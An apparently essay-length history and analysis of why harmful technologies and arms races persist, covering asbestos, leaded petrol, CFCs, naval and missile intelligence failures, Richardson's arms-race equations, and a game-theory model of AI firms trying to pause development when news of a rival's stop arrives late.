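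Arthur's buyers have no stake in a technology beyond their own purchase. The American historian Thomas Hughes studied organisations with a larger stake. He argued that society shapes a technology while it is young, but that the technology increasingly shapes society as it acquires factories, trained staff and institutions whose future depends on it. He called this technological momentum.

One of his cases was the German chemical industry. BASF built large high-pressure plants to make ammonia, and demand for explosives in the First World War led it to build more. After the war the company had spare equipment and engineers, so it applied the same methods to making methanol and then to making petrol from coal. The petrol couldn't compete with cheap oil, and in December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, obtained a guaranteed price for it from Hitler's government.

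Ordinary profit creates a similar pressure, even when owners make no error of judgement. Suppose a factory costs £90 million to build and will earn £10 million a year above its running costs for ten years. Before construction, a ban would cost the owner £10 million in expected profit. On the day the factory opens, a ban would cost £100 million, because the owner can't recover the construction money. The owner then has ten times as much reason to fight a ban. An investor who has paid for an AI data centre would likewise have more reason to fight one than before.

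People may also persist when it would be better to stop. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play an executive making investments. Of these, 119 chose which of a company's two divisions would receive research money, saw how both divisions then performed, and divided a second sum between them. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it 64.8 per cent of the new money, while those whose chosen division had done well gave it 46.0 per cent. Staw called this escalating commitment.

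Others have had difficulty reproducing the result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) adapted Staw's materials to decisions about advertising and product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 students. In five, participants reinvested slightly more after good results than after bad. The averages across all seven were 54.1 per cent after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) also had 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw.

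The effect may depend on circumstances. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment. Armstrong and colleagues add that Staw's participants had too little information to know whether reinvesting was a mistake. Psychological escalation is therefore a less secure explanation than lock-in or profit. The asbestos and lead companies had strong financial reasons to continue, whether or not escalation also affected their managers.

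### Three industries on the same scale

The European Environment Agency collected histories of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes published in 2001 and 2013. The first covers 14 cases, including asbestos and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the second adds leaded petrol. The volumes describe many cases in which credible warnings came years or decades before any effective response.

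The agency mostly chose cases in which the warnings proved right, so the collection is a poor guide to how often early alarms are false. Two contributors to the second volume partly addressed this by examining 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, and they judged that only four were false.

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898, from a British factory inspector | 1924–25, after deaths among workers making the additive | 1974, from two chemists |
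| Scale at that date | About 30,000 tonnes a year worldwide, under 1 per cent of the later peak | On sale for less than three years | About 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main compounds, close to their peak |
| Latency of the harm | Often 20 to 50 years for mesothelioma, a cancer | Days or weeks for acute poisoning, years for damage from low doses | Years for the gas to reach the ozone layer, then decades of damage |
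| Who disputed the evidence | Manufacturers and mining interests | The additive's makers and the scientists they paid | Producers, and for a time several European governments |
| Date of the stop | 1999 in Britain, none worldwide | 1996 for road vehicles in the United States, 2021 in the last country | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 in developing ones, with small exemptions |
| Harm still to come | Cancers from past exposure, and asbestos in existing buildings | Lead in soil, and lasting effects on people exposed as children | Extra ultraviolet radiation until the ozone layer recovers |

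### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among the dusty trades that were easily shown to endanger health. A medical inspector had put the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had died from inhaling asbestos dust. The man said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray believed that factories were already controlling the dust better and that the disease would become less common.

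Latency made such reassurance hard to test. Someone who cleaned up a factory in 1906 might not find out until the 1920s or later whether the change had worked. In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of the long-serving workers it examined. The resulting rules controlled dust in asbestos factories but did little to protect the builders, dockers and insulation workers who handled the finished product. World asbestos output grew more than tenfold over the next half-century.

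The cancers took longer to identify. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported about ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale. Its owner, Turner & Newall, had tried to stop him from publishing. Five years later doctors in South Africa linked mesothelioma to asbestos, and some of their patients had lived near the mines but never worked in them.

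Because the asbestos industry was growing so fast, the cases of disease seen at any time understated how many would follow. World output doubled about every ten and a half years from 1900 until it peaked at nearly 5 million tonnes in the late 1970s. With a latency of 40 years, the cases doctors saw during that growth reflected an industry one-fourteenth of its size by then. Even if all exposure had ended at that point, most of the disease it had already caused would not yet have appeared.

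Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, 101 years after Deane's report. About 2,500 people a year still died of mesothelioma there during the 2010s. World asbestos production remains above a million tonnes a year, mainly in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil.

### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died and more than thirty others became ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Workers had also died at other plants. The makers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925.

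The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop too gradually for people to notice. He predicted that by the time the public and government understood the danger, nearly all petrol would contain lead and many cars would be unable to run on anything else. He was describing Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book, and he wanted to act on it.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to study 252 men. Early in 1926 it found no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it added that longer experience might reveal chronic disease and that research should continue. Sales resumed, and by 1936 about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead.

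For the next four decades, laboratories funded by the industry did most of the research. The leading authority was Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. He held that the body coped with lead below a certain threshold, and he expected critics to prove otherwise before anyone restricted the additive. Genus and Stirling use "Kehoe problem" to mean the danger of letting one or two experts dominate a field, and they note that his threshold was wrong.

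In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had developed sensitive ways to measure lead, argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount. The Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Ethyl fought it in court and lost. As the reductions took effect, Americans' average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, though many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

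### Why CFCs were different

Midgley also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. They seemed ideal because they were neither flammable nor toxic. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, argued that CFCs were so stable that they could drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them down and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

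This was a prediction, and producers pointed out that nobody had observed any loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 per cent in a decade. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

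In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. As the evidence strengthened, governments moved to a full phase-out, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

The warning came when the industry was close to its peak. By Collingridge's reasoning, control should then have been slow and costly, but several things made it easier.

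Substitutes for CFCs existed or could be developed. Manufacturers of spray cans could use hydrocarbons or a simple pump. Replacing the CFCs in refrigerators was harder, but in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Users could keep their refrigerators while the chemical inside changed. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

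A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the supply, but CFCs provided only around 2 per cent of its revenue. Regulators could deal with a few large firms that had other products to sell and could expect to make the replacements. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air and the loss of ozone directly, so governments could act without waiting decades for skin cancers to appear. With asbestos, scientists had to wait for people to become ill and then argue about the cause. Measuring CFCs in the air also helps to expose cheating. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

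Finally, the treaty reduced what countries gained by staying out. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty or, later, export to them. The rules also covered products containing CFCs. A country that stayed out in the hope of taking over the market would have found few customers. The treaty took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of consumption had joined, which reassured early members that they would not be acting alone. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money to help them switch.

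The Protocol was corrigible in Collingridge's sense, because governments could tighten its limits after regular scientific reviews without negotiating a new treaty each time. This let them begin with a modest cut while the science was uncertain.

They were also fortunate that the ozone layer can repair itself, though it does so slowly because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. The Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. A NASA team calculated in 2009 that, without controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

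### Delay or organised interest

If late evidence explained the slow response to asbestos and leaded petrol, governments should have acted soon after the evidence arrived. They didn't. The table dates the main evidence generously, ignoring the 1930 asbestos study and the early deaths from lead:

| | First warning to main evidence | Main evidence to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898–1960: 62 years | 1960–1999: 39 years |
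| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1925–1965: 40 years | 1965–1996: 31 years |
| CFCs in rich countries | 1974–1985: 11 years | 1985–1996: 11 years |

The dates in the middle are a matter of judgement, since evidence builds up gradually. Latency alone cannot explain the final column, or why countries with access to the same research stopped at such different times. Iceland and Norway, which had no asbestos mines to protect, introduced bans in 1983 and 1984. Canada, for many years a leading producer, challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. It did not adopt its own ban until 2018.

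Some of the differences have other causes. For example, poor countries took longer to remove lead from petrol partly because their refineries needed expensive equipment. But commercial interest also contributed to the delay. Innospec, the last big manufacturer of the lead additive, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

General Motors provides better evidence, because its interests changed. The company, a founding owner of Ethyl, sold its share in 1962. In the 1970s it chose to meet new pollution limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so it needed unleaded petrol to be on sale everywhere. General Motors had brought lead into petrol and now had a reason to want it out, although lead's effects on the body had not changed.

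DuPont manufactured both tetraethyl lead and CFCs, and it resisted controls on both. It gave up CFCs within three years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, when it expected to sell the replacements. Profit may not have been the deciding factor, because the evidence against CFCs was also unusually clear.

Delay still did great damage. A Dutch study cited in *Late lessons from early warnings* estimated 52,600 asbestos victims in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. The country banned asbestos in 1993. The study calculated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of them, or 65 per cent. The others would have become ill anyway, mostly because of exposure before 1965.

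Latency and organised interest also reinforce each other. Latency gave the asbestos and lead industries time to acquire customers, factories and political allies before the harm was obvious. The industries then used some of that strength to dispute the evidence or control who produced it, which lengthened the delay. Organised interest better explains why governments took so long to act once they had good evidence, while latency better explains how the industries became so strong and why people kept dying after the bans.

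None of these industries was a technological race in the full sense, which made it easier to stop using asbestos and lead. A country that banned asbestos protected its own workers even if its neighbours kept using it, and a city that switched to unleaded petrol had cleaner air even if other cities did not. Governments could benefit from stopping alone, yet many waited decades. A country that gave up CFCs alone protected nobody for long, because the gases spread around the world, but it did not make itself vulnerable to a rival.

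## Arms races run on late news about the rival

A country that gives up a weapon may have to face a rival that kept it, so governments study one another's forces before deciding what to build. Their information is usually out of date because spies may need months or years to find out about a new weapon. A warship or missile also takes years to build, so a government orders weapons based on a forecast of what the rival will have by the time they are ready. It often learns whether the forecast was right only after ordering them.

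Suppose a battleship takes three years to build, and news of a rival's orders takes a year to arrive. A government that wants to match the rival in 1912 has to order its ships in 1909, based on what the rival had ordered by 1908. The order therefore depends on a four-year forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, the consequences last for the life of the ships.

### The naval scare of 1909

In the autumn of 1908 the British Admiralty learned that Germany had promised shipyards the contracts for two dreadnoughts months ahead of its published schedule. Dreadnoughts were fast, heavily armed battleships that had made older ones obsolete. Britain expected to have 18 by the spring of 1912 and had assumed that Germany would have 13. If Germany was starting and finishing ships early, it might have 17, or even 21.

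The evidence for the early start was good. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces much of it to the naval attaché in Berlin and to Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers and a former naval officer. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until April. In March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted promising the contracts early. He said he did it to get a better price and still expected delivery 36 months after April.

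The Admiralty did not believe him, but neither ship entered service early. The director of naval intelligence thought Germany could complete its ships in "little more than two years", but German yards took 36 to 40 months. British visitors had toured Germany's excellent shipyards and gun factories, but they knew much less about the German navy's hasty design changes or the late deliveries from the combine that made almost all its armour plate.

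Britain ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and eight in 1909, after a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government confirmed the last four in July, by then also citing new Italian and Austrian ships. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than Britain had expected before the scare.

The Admiralty could hardly have waited for proof of its forecast. By its own figures, a British dreadnought took two years to build, so to have a ship in the spring of 1912, it had to order it by the spring of 1910. Even at the speed the Admiralty feared, a German ship begun in November 1908 would not have been ready until about the end of 1910, so the simplest test of the forecast would have come after the deadline for ordering.

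Philip Dumas, the previous attaché, said he had given the Admiralty a more innocent explanation in August 1908, that German yards were starting early to avoid dismissing workers during a slump. But Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy, wanted "a large margin against lying", and he took the Schichau yard's refusal to admit the new attaché as a sign of secret building. Seligmann thinks the navy's leaders were probably being prudent, which seems fair, since Tirpitz had just admitted to something he had always denied. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had wrongly dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", but the German fleet that the Admiralty feared did not appear.

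### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun. Many American politicians and officers concluded that their country was falling behind. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal history of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares the American forecasts with what the Soviet Union had. The September 1961 figures below come from the State Department's text of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

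| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, February 1960 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Main estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| Main estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | no figure | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

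The analysts knew that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably assumed that it planned to deploy the missile widely. But the SS-6 was enormous and could not hold its supercooled fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. Where they lacked evidence, the analysts also used the United States as a guide. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) describes how they projected Soviet production of up to 500 missiles a year from what American industry could do.

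Several clues suggested that the forecasts were too high. By August 1959 an expert panel had counted only 25 Soviet tests, though it had expected 30 to 40. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that the predicted force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find signs of them. In 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. The Air Force concluded that the searchers were missing the missiles. So little of the country had been photographed that nobody could prove the Air Force wrong. The search became harder in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to several of the suspected sites.

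Satellite photographs settled the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 a reconnaissance satellite returned its first usable film of the Soviet Union, and in December another photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, said the gap was a hoax. By September analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where they thought ICBMs were most likely to be, and they cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25.

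John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. Robert McNamara, his Secretary of Defense, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that it took him about three weeks to learn that the gap did not exist. Even so, in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for double the production capacity for Minuteman, the new American ICBM. When the September estimate appeared, the Air Force still had no Minuteman missiles on alert. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and another 656 on its Polaris submarines.

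The satellites had corrected the count of existing launchers, but they could not show how many more the Soviet Union planned to build. The September estimate still assumed that the Soviet Union wanted several hundred, and judged that the country could add 100 or more a year from about 1963. A careful planner could therefore accept the new count and still want a large American force.

It is hard to find a calculation that required a thousand missiles. Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles. The final figure came out of bargaining between the White House, the Pentagon and Congress, and one Pentagon adviser later called it a round number. In December 1963 Kermit Gordon, the budget director, told President Johnson that 950 would virtually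 meet the official goal even under pessimistic assumptions. Yet the schedule he recommended in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* still rose to 1,200 by 1969.

### When the news comes in time and changes nothing

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1942, when President Roosevelt approved the project's full cost, Germany had given up trying to make a bomb in time for the war, but American intelligence did not know this. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved.

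This news came two years too late for Roosevelt's decision but eight months before the first test. There was still time to stop the project, but almost nobody suggested it. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would now not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

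Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did leave. In an account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he says he had stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He resigned when he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he was gone by Christmas 1944. He already had doubts. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had been shocked that March to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's true purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider.

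Rotblat later described in *Leaving the Bomb Project* why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists put off debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Robert Wilson, who led one of the laboratory's divisions, remembered its director, Robert Oppenheimer, arguing that the founders of the United Nations needed to know that such a weapon existed.

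None of these reasons depended on a German bomb. The CERN Courier notes that scientists at Los Alamos also knew Japan lacked the resources to make one. The project had been acquiring other purposes for some time, and in May 1943 its oversight committee had discussed the Japanese fleet as a possible first target. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) claims that British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but that the Americans did not accept this. The claim comes from a campaigning newsletter, but if it is right, the news was available before the project had spent most of its money.

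One way to tell whether a delay in news mattered is to ask whether the news would have changed the decision if it had arrived in time. In 1909 the British Cabinet gave in largely because it believed that German ships would be ready early, so better information about German yards would probably have led it to order fewer ships. At Los Alamos the information arrived and the work continued. Faster intelligence would have done little to stop a programme that no longer depended on its original justification. The missile gap is a mixed case. Kennedy's first increase might have been smaller if the satellite pictures had come a year sooner, but most of the later Minuteman decisions came after the pictures.

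### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War. He set it out most fully in *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960, after his death. Two countries have arms levels *x* and *y*, which change at these rates:

*x*′ = *k*·*y* − *a*·*x* + *g*

*y*′ = *l*·*x* − *b*·*y* + *h*

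The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and *a* and *b* measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The terms *g* and *h* represent grievances or ambitions, which lead each country to arm even if the other has no arms.

Suppose the first country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The second eventually responds by adding *l*/*b* units, and the first adds *k*/*a* units for each of those. The original unit therefore leads the first country to add (*k*·*l*)/(*a*·*b*) more. If *a*·*b* is greater than *k*·*l*, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and arms levels settle. If it is smaller, each round is larger and arms levels keep growing.

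For example, suppose *a* and *b* are 1 and *k* and *l* are 0.5, all per year. Each unit a country adds then leads it, through its rival's response, to add another quarter of a unit, so the race is stable. If *g* and *h* are 10, both countries settle at an arms level of 20. But if *a* and *b* are 0.5 and *k* and *l* are 1, each added unit leads to four more.

Now suppose that each country sees the other's arms only after a delay of τ years. The first equation becomes

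*x*′(*t*) = *k*·*y*(*t* − τ) − *a*·*x*(*t*) + *g*

and the second changes in the same way. The resting level stays where it was, because an old report about a country that has not changed is still accurate.

The stability condition stays the same too. A disturbance that changes in proportion to e^(λ*t*) must satisfy

(λ + *a*)(λ + *b*) = *k*·*l*·e^(−2λτ)

A disturbance grows if λ is positive and dies away if λ is negative. If *a*·*b* is greater than *k*·*l*, λ cannot be zero or positive, because the left side of the equation would be at least *a*·*b* and the right side at most *k*·*l*. The same comparison of sizes rules out swings that persist or grow, for which λ is complex. Every disturbance therefore dies away, however long the delay.

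If *a*·*b* is less than *k*·*l*, the left side is smaller when λ is zero. As λ increases, the left side grows without limit and the right side does not grow, so they meet at some positive λ. The race therefore escalates without limit, whatever the delay. A longer delay only slows the growth, because it makes the right side fall faster and the two sides meet at a smaller λ.

| Delay in seeing the rival | Stable race: time for a disturbance to halve | Runaway race: time for arms to double |
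|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 year | 2.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 years | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 3 years | 4.1 years | 4.8 years |

These figures are the long-run rates for the two examples above. Late news slows the growth in a runaway race because each country reacts to the smaller force its rival used to have. It also slows the return to calm in a stable race.

Delay could destabilise the controllers discussed earlier because it made their corrections late. In Richardson's model, the correction comes from a country's own costs, which it is assumed to feel at once. If a parliament approved ships years before it felt the expense, the model could also produce growing swings. For example, a country with no rival whose restraint lags by θ years has growing swings once *a*·θ exceeds about 1.57.

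Richardson tested his theory on the military budgets of the two European alliances between 1909 and 1913 and found a close fit. This is weak evidence, because he had only four data points and everyone already knew those years had ended in war.

### Worst-case planning and orders that cannot be undone

If late news neither starts a runaway nor stops one in this model, something else must explain the damage in the historical cases. One important difference is that governments forecast from old readings instead of simply reacting to them, and their forecasts lean towards the worst case. McNamara (1967), in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case". His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* had predicted 600 to 700 Soviet launchers for the 1968 fiscal year, although the official estimate was 514 to 582.

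Unlike delay, exaggeration can change whether Richardson's model is stable. If both countries multiply their estimates of the other's arms by *m*, the race is stable only when *a*·*b* is greater than *m*²·*k*·*l*. The stable example above becomes a runaway race once each country estimates the other's arms at more than twice their true level. In February 1960 the main American forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, though an error that large could not last once the first good photographs arrived.

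Adding a fixed margin is less dangerous. It has the same effect as a larger grievance, so both countries end up with more arms, but the race still settles. In the stable example, if each country assumes that the other has ten more units than it does, both settle at 30 instead of 20.

Delay gives planners a reason to add these margins. Few surprises are plausible when forecasting the enemy's fleet a month ahead, but a planner forecasting it four years ahead, with poor information about the shipyards, can easily defend doubling the figure. Better intelligence can therefore calm a race by narrowing the range of plausible fleet sizes, even if the most likely forecast stays the same.

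Countries in Richardson's model can also disarm as smoothly as they arm, so they eventually undo their mistakes. Real governments seldom scrap a new battleship just because the reason for ordering it has disappeared. Suppose both countries in the stable example are at 20 when a false report leads the first to build ten extra units. If the first can get rid of them, both return to 20, but if it keeps them, it stays at 30 and the second rises to 25 in response. The first then sees a real increase of five units and may conclude that the false report was partly right.

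Something like this may have happened after the missile gap. In his 1967 speech, McNamara conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal. He said Soviet planners could not read American intentions either and had reacted to the American build-up. By mid-1964, according to records published by the State Department, American analysts put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers. By September 1968, the Pentagon counted about 900. The Soviet Union might have built much of this force anyway.

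### Wohlstetter's objection

The idea that each side builds weapons in response to the other's was close to official doctrine by the late 1960s. The Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) calls this the "action-reaction phenomenon". McNamara argued that if the United States built a heavy missile defence, the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel it out.

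Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had spent years at the RAND Corporation, disputed this account in two articles. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he complained that nobody had said what was supposed to be racing. "Arms" could mean budgets, launchers, warheads, explosive power or accuracy, and these need not rise together. Inflation-adjusted American spending on strategic forces and the total explosive power of the arsenal had both fallen since about 1960, which is hard to reconcile with an arms spiral.

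In his second article, Wohlstetter also checked the claim that Americans routinely exaggerated the threat. He examined 51 predictions that two Secretaries of Defense had given Congress about Soviet missiles and bombers not yet visibly under construction. After the missile gap the predictions were generally too low, even as the belief that the Pentagon always overestimated Soviet forces became popular. For example, even McNamara's deliberately pessimistic figure for 1968 was well short of the 900 or so launchers that the Soviet Union had by that September.

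A later article in The New York Review of Books called 20 years of predictions about the Soviet military threat "consistently exaggerated". Given Wohlstetter's count, that is too sweeping, at least for missile launchers in the 1960s. But launchers were only part of the threat. In the mid-1960s American officials worried that a new defensive system near Leningrad might shoot down missiles, and this worry helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile. The system turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft.

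The errors later changed direction again. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, Team B, challenge its estimates, partly because of complaints like Wohlstetter's that they had been too optimistic. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites intelligence projections from that period of as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The actual number was less than half that. Forecasters seem to have corrected for their previous mistake, which they could see clearly only after circumstances had changed.

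Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, accepts part of Wohlstetter's criticism, agreeing that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs. But he points out that the two countries regarded each other as their main adversary and were "almost desperately attentive" to each other's weapons programmes. Richardson's equations help to reconcile these positions. Falling budgets are evidence against a runaway race, but two countries can react strongly to each other and still have a stable race if cost restrains them enough.

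Wohlstetter makes a stronger case against a runaway arms race than against the two sides reacting to each other at all. After the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the Soviet Union kept building and overtook it in ICBMs within a few years. This looks like a country following its own plan, but it could also be a late response to the American build-up, because missiles that entered service in 1969 came from decisions made years earlier. A government that stops building may have to watch its rival's forces grow for several years before it can tell whether the rival is responding to its restraint.

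## Stopping together when each side learns late that the other has stopped

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". Both described a race that each side would leave if it could count on the others to leave too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and works out how quickly such firms need to learn of one another's decisions.

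### Where the race ends if everyone can see

In the model, two firms improve a technology at the same steady speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a hazard rate that depends on the more advanced firm's level of technology, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only development is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from the technology they have built.

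Suppose that each unit of development raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, and that the hazard rate is λ. A firm that continues increases its future profits at rate α but risks losing all of them at rate λ. While λ is below α, the firm gains by continuing whatever its rival does. Once λ exceeds α, it prefers to stop if its rival stops too. The ceiling on the race is the point where λ equals α.

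If each firm sees the other's decision at once, neither goes past the ceiling. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice immediately, have no reason to continue, and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.

Perfect information about a rival prevents an endless race, but the ceiling is still too high for the firms' own good. When both advance together, each firm's profits grow only at rate α − β, because each erodes the other's. Someone who owned both firms would therefore stop when λ reached α − β. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 20 per cent per unit of time. The single owner would stop after about 4.6 units, while the competitors would carry on until about 8.0. The chance of disaster during that extra time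 is 71 per cent.

### When news of a stop is late

Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay. After a firm stops, its rival finds out at rate ω, so the average lag is 1/ω. Until the news arrives, the rival cannot tell whether the firm has stopped or is still racing. The news is always true, but it does not include when the firm stopped.

To isolate the effect of the delay, they hold the hazard constant at a level above α, so that both firms would already rather stop together than continue. Their example uses α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a hazard of 1 and a discount rate *r* of 0.1, which is the rate at which firms mark down future income. These are the values of each outcome, as multiples of a firm's current profit:

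| Outcome | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never finds out | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But a firm that stops unnoticed does worse than if it had raced, because its rival keeps taking its customers and keeps endangering them both. The value of stopping first lies between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the rival is likely to find out. It equals the value of racing when the detection rate is

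ω̄ = *r*α/(λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 here, or an average lag of 15 units. If detection is slower than that, racing for ever is an equilibrium, and it ends in disaster with certainty.

This limit is surprisingly generous. At a hazard of 1, disaster comes after one unit of time on average, so with a lag of 15 units the news would arrive before the disaster only once in 16 attempts. Stopping is still as good as racing because the firm has so little to lose. The limit is tighter when the technology is less dangerous or the firms are less patient, as other values in the same formula show:

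| Hazard | Discount rate | Longest average lag before endless racing becomes an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

A halt is still possible when detection is slow. Even when the lag is longer than the limit, there is another equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm that expects its rival to stop today gains by stopping today, without waiting for proof. When news arrives late, a race can therefore continue because each side expects the other to continue, but a change in expectations could end it.

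When detection is faster than ω̄, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. Each firm would still rather stop second, because the one that stops later ends up with the better technology. Both therefore hold out in the hope that the other will stop first, which makes this a war of attrition.

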